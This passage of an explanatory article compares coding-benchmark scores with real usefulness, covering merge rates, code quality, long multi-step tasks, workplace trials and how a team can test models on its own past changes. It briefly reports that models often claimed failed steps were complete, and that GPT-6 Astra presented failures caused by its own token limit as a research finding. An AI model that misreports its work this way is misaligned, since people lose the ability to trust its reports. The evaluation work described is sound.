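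METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid fix had failed. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. The two results are compatible, since one in 27 could reflect a true rate as high as 18%. If OpenAI is right, though, maintainers would accept some patches that fail the tests, and the real gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

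METR does not conclude that the models could not write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the rejections. METR accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but objects to reading a score of 60% as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

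The fifth model in the study was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. Later models may write cleaner code. METR's data are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had been the best at their release. Subtracting 24 points from Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 would penalise the same faults twice, because that benchmark's grading already includes maintainers' reasons for refusing a change.

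### Correct code of very different quality

Buyers may not be able to judge how clean a model's code is from how often it is correct. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) argue that correctness and quality are unrelated. They translated 85 HumanEval tasks into C# and gave them to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3. For each of the 340 solutions, they measured the share of tests passed and computed a quality score from properties such as the code's complexity and naming style. The correlation between the two was 0.075, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

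That figure is based on individual solutions, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because correctness varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. Only 16 of the 340 solutions counted as failures, and all four models averaged between 96% and 99% on correctness. The relationship might be quite different on harder tasks, where many solutions fail.

Ghalandarian and colleagues also describe the models' rankings on correctness and quality as completely reversed, but their own results don't support this:

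| Model | Correctness | Rank | Quality score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.5% | 1 | 40.1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3% | 2 | 37.7 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 98.0% | 3 | 40.8 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 4 | 38.3 | 3 |

The rank correlation here is exactly 0, whereas a complete reversal would give −1. Four models are too few to show much either way. They can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match between two rankings would happen by chance one time in 24.

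The separate measurements are more useful than the correlation, and they show differences that a pass rate near 98% does not. GPT-4's solutions had on average about twice as many independent paths through the code as Claude's (5.2 against 2.5), which generally makes code harder to test and change. Claude's code was simpler but used a median of 157 megabytes of memory, compared with 6 for Grok's.

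Newer models can also get similar scores while writing code with different faults. Orlanski ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on SlopCodeBench, in which a model extends its own program over a series of checkpoints. Opus had a core score of 53.8% and Codex 51.6%. Opus tended to copy and paste code, while Codex added too many layers of abstraction, and both wrote functions that did too much. A team maintaining the code would still notice these differences years after it passed the tests.

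### Building on earlier work

Most benchmarks grade a code change once and then discard it, so a poor design doesn't make the model's later work harder. *Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the model has to keep building on its own code. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, and each request allows two to four hours of work. In one task, the model writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Most steps test old behaviour as well as new, and a run solves the task only if it earns full credit at every step.

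Nine models attempted each task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving its task in 18.5% of runs, with Claude Fable 5.1 close behind at 17.8%, well within the margin of error. No model solved 38 of the tasks in any of its runs. The table shows the six models that also have scores on FrontierCode 2.0; its last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Runs that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once | Successful runs per solved task (of 4) |
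|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 18.5% | 31.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 6.9% | 15.9% | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.8% | 24.6% | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 10.1% | 27.5% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 6.5% | 15.9% | 1.6 |

Models with higher FrontierCode scores tend to have higher solve rates, but the relationship is loose. The rank correlation is 0.6, and two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scores nearly the same as Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode but solves far fewer of the long tasks. The models ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of that gap.

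Fable 5.1's 49 successful runs fell on just 17 tasks. With a 17.8% chance of success on every task, it would have solved 54% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. It actually solved 24.6%, so it tends to solve a task either most of the time or never. Gemini 4 Argon had only 28 successful runs, but they were spread over 19 tasks, so a second or third attempt helps more with Gemini than with Fable.

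Long chains are hard partly because failures compound across steps. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps. If steps succeeded independently, it would complete a task of eight steps, the median length, only about 1% of the time (0.568⁸). The real rate is far higher because successes and failures cluster. Across all models, steps succeed 70.2% of the time after a passed step but only 14.1% of the time after a failed one.

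That difference could arise because a fault left in the code ruins later steps, or because some tasks are hard from beginning to end. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these explanations by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones. For now, it is clear only that failures start early. On average over the first fifth of a task's steps, 54.7% of Opus 5.5's runs had passed everything so far. This fell to 19.2% by the last fifth, with the sharpest drop between the first and second fifths. In tasks that begin with an empty folder, the first step is also the largest, since the model has to write a complete working system.

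The models rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the model reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. These clean reports were weak evidence of success, since 57% of the steps that had one still failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more reliable. 26% of its steps with a clean report failed, compared with 43% of all its steps.

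The model had often checked its work only against its own reading of the requirements. Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout engine that passed every visible test but sized floating elements wrongly. Only two of the visible tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. In successful runs, the model more often compared its output with something independent, such as the original program or an official test suite.

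A developer working with Opus 5.5 would probably notice a broken first step and ask for a repair before moving on. Nobody does this in the benchmark, so the 18.5% solve rate doesn't measure the share of long projects that a developer could finish with the model.

### What happens when people use the models

Trials with people can measure that help directly. METR ran a randomised controlled trial in early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, and found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that this is partly because much real work has requirements that tests can't check, so scores from automatically graded tasks may exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's later figures fit this explanation. If 42% of passing patches also fell short of the human standard in early 2025, usable patches covered only 23% to 30%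 of the benchmark.

The trial measured early-2025 tools, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 speeds developers up. A slowdown on one kind of work also doesn't imply a slowdown on another. In the small CORE-Bench experiment, agents cut the time people needed by about half.

Epoch AI has tested recent models by giving them its own staff's jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and the context a new employee would get. They had one attempt per task and no help.

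*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements for a human employee. This isn't the share of tasks they completed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

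Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November, and again none met Epoch's standard. Even models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index did not yet produce work that Epoch could use without revision.

The exercise is a limited measure of programming ability because much of the work isn't software, and the models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the 65% average lower than it would otherwise be.

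### Why people use models that often fail

Developers now rely on coding agents every day, and a benchmark score near 50% is no reason to think they are wrong to do so. On a benchmark, the model attempts every task alone, but developers can choose which tasks to delegate and can correct the results.

Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, and instructing the model and reviewing its work take *c* minutes. With probability *p* the result is good enough, and otherwise the developer starts again by hand. The expected time is

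*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*,

which is less than *h* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. For a one-hour task with 15 minutes of instruction and review, the model has to succeed only a quarter of the time to be worth trying. A 50% success rate then gives these averages:

| How the developer works | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Does everything by hand | 60 minutes |
| Delegates everything and redoes the failures | 45 minutes |
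| Delegates only the half of the tasks that suit the model (90% success instead of 10%) | 40.5 minutes |
| Delegates everything and repairs the failures in 20 minutes each | 25 minutes |
| Delegates everything and redoes the failures, but needs 35 minutes to instruct and review | 65 minutes |

The effort needed to repair a failure matters most here, and a benchmark score doesn't include it. In FrontierCode's jsonschema task, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each warning through the new function and scored zero. A maintainer could probably have had the rest fixed with one comment. Feedback generally seems to help a good deal. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, all four models completed far fewer tasks when they got every requirement at once and no fault reports.

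Retrying helps too, if someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Three extra attempts raised the share of Multi-Step SWE tasks solved from 10.1% to 27.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only from 17.8% to 24.6% for Fable 5.1.

The last row of the table shows how a capable model can still slow people down. Review may use up all the time saved, especially for large changes in code the reviewer knows less well. The calculation also assumes the reviewer catches every mistake. A fault that gets through can take longer to fix later than the whole task would have taken by hand.

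### Building a small test from past changes

An organisation can measure its own *p*, *c* and repair time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends picking tasks that people really do, trying AI on them and repeating the exercise regularly. For a software team, the obvious source is its own record of merged changes:

1. Draw 30 to 50 recent changes at random from the kind of work the team wants to delegate. Choosing memorable ones would favour unusual problems.
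2. Restore the code to its state before each change and delete the later history, which contains the answer. Block access to any other copy.
3. Write the instruction from the original request, adding only what a new colleague could not have found in the code.
4. Run each system in the harness, and at the effort level, that the team would actually use.
5. Run the existing tests, then have two engineers review each patch without knowing where it came from. Mix in the original human changes, as METR did, to find out how strict the reviewers are.
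6. Record how long each review took and how long it takes to make a rejected patch acceptable.

The number of tasks limits what the team can conclude:

| Tasks | 95% margin on a score near 50% | Failure rate that a perfect score could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 28% |
| 30 | ±18 points | 11% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 7% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 4% |

Thirty tasks are enough to tell a system that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time, but not to choose between two systems with similar success rates. If there are ten tasks that only one of the two systems solves, a nine-to-one split is fairly strong evidence that the winner is better, but an eight-to-two split is not, because equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

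Review takes the most time. Testing two systems on 30 tasks produces 90 patches, counting the original changes. If two engineers each spend 15 minutes on every patch, review takes 45 hours, not counting any repairs. A team without that much time would do better to test fewer systems before dropping the second reviewer, because the METR study shows how much can depend on one person's taste.

Such a test can easily have the same flaws as the public benchmarks. A company's own tests will often be too strict, for the same reason OpenAI gives for the tests in SWE-Bench Pro, so somebody has to read each failure before blaming the model. The original request may also leave out decisions that colleagues made in a meeting.

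Merged changes are also a biased sample. They exclude work the team abandoned and usually the hours spent working out what to build. A team's work may also be more specialised than any public benchmark. Specific Labs based its Real-SWE tasks on jobs such as calculating taxes and migrating customers, where each company has its own rules, so a result from one company may not hold at another.

Reviewers may recognise a colleague's change or a model's style, so blinding is never perfect. Blinding works better if each engineer reviews only changes made before they joined or in parts of the code they rarely touch. However, they may then miss conventions that the code's usual owner would enforce.

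A team that keeps adjusting its prompts until the 30 tasks pass has fitted its setup to those tasks. It should set aside a third of them until the setup is final, and draw new tasks from later changes when the next model comes out.
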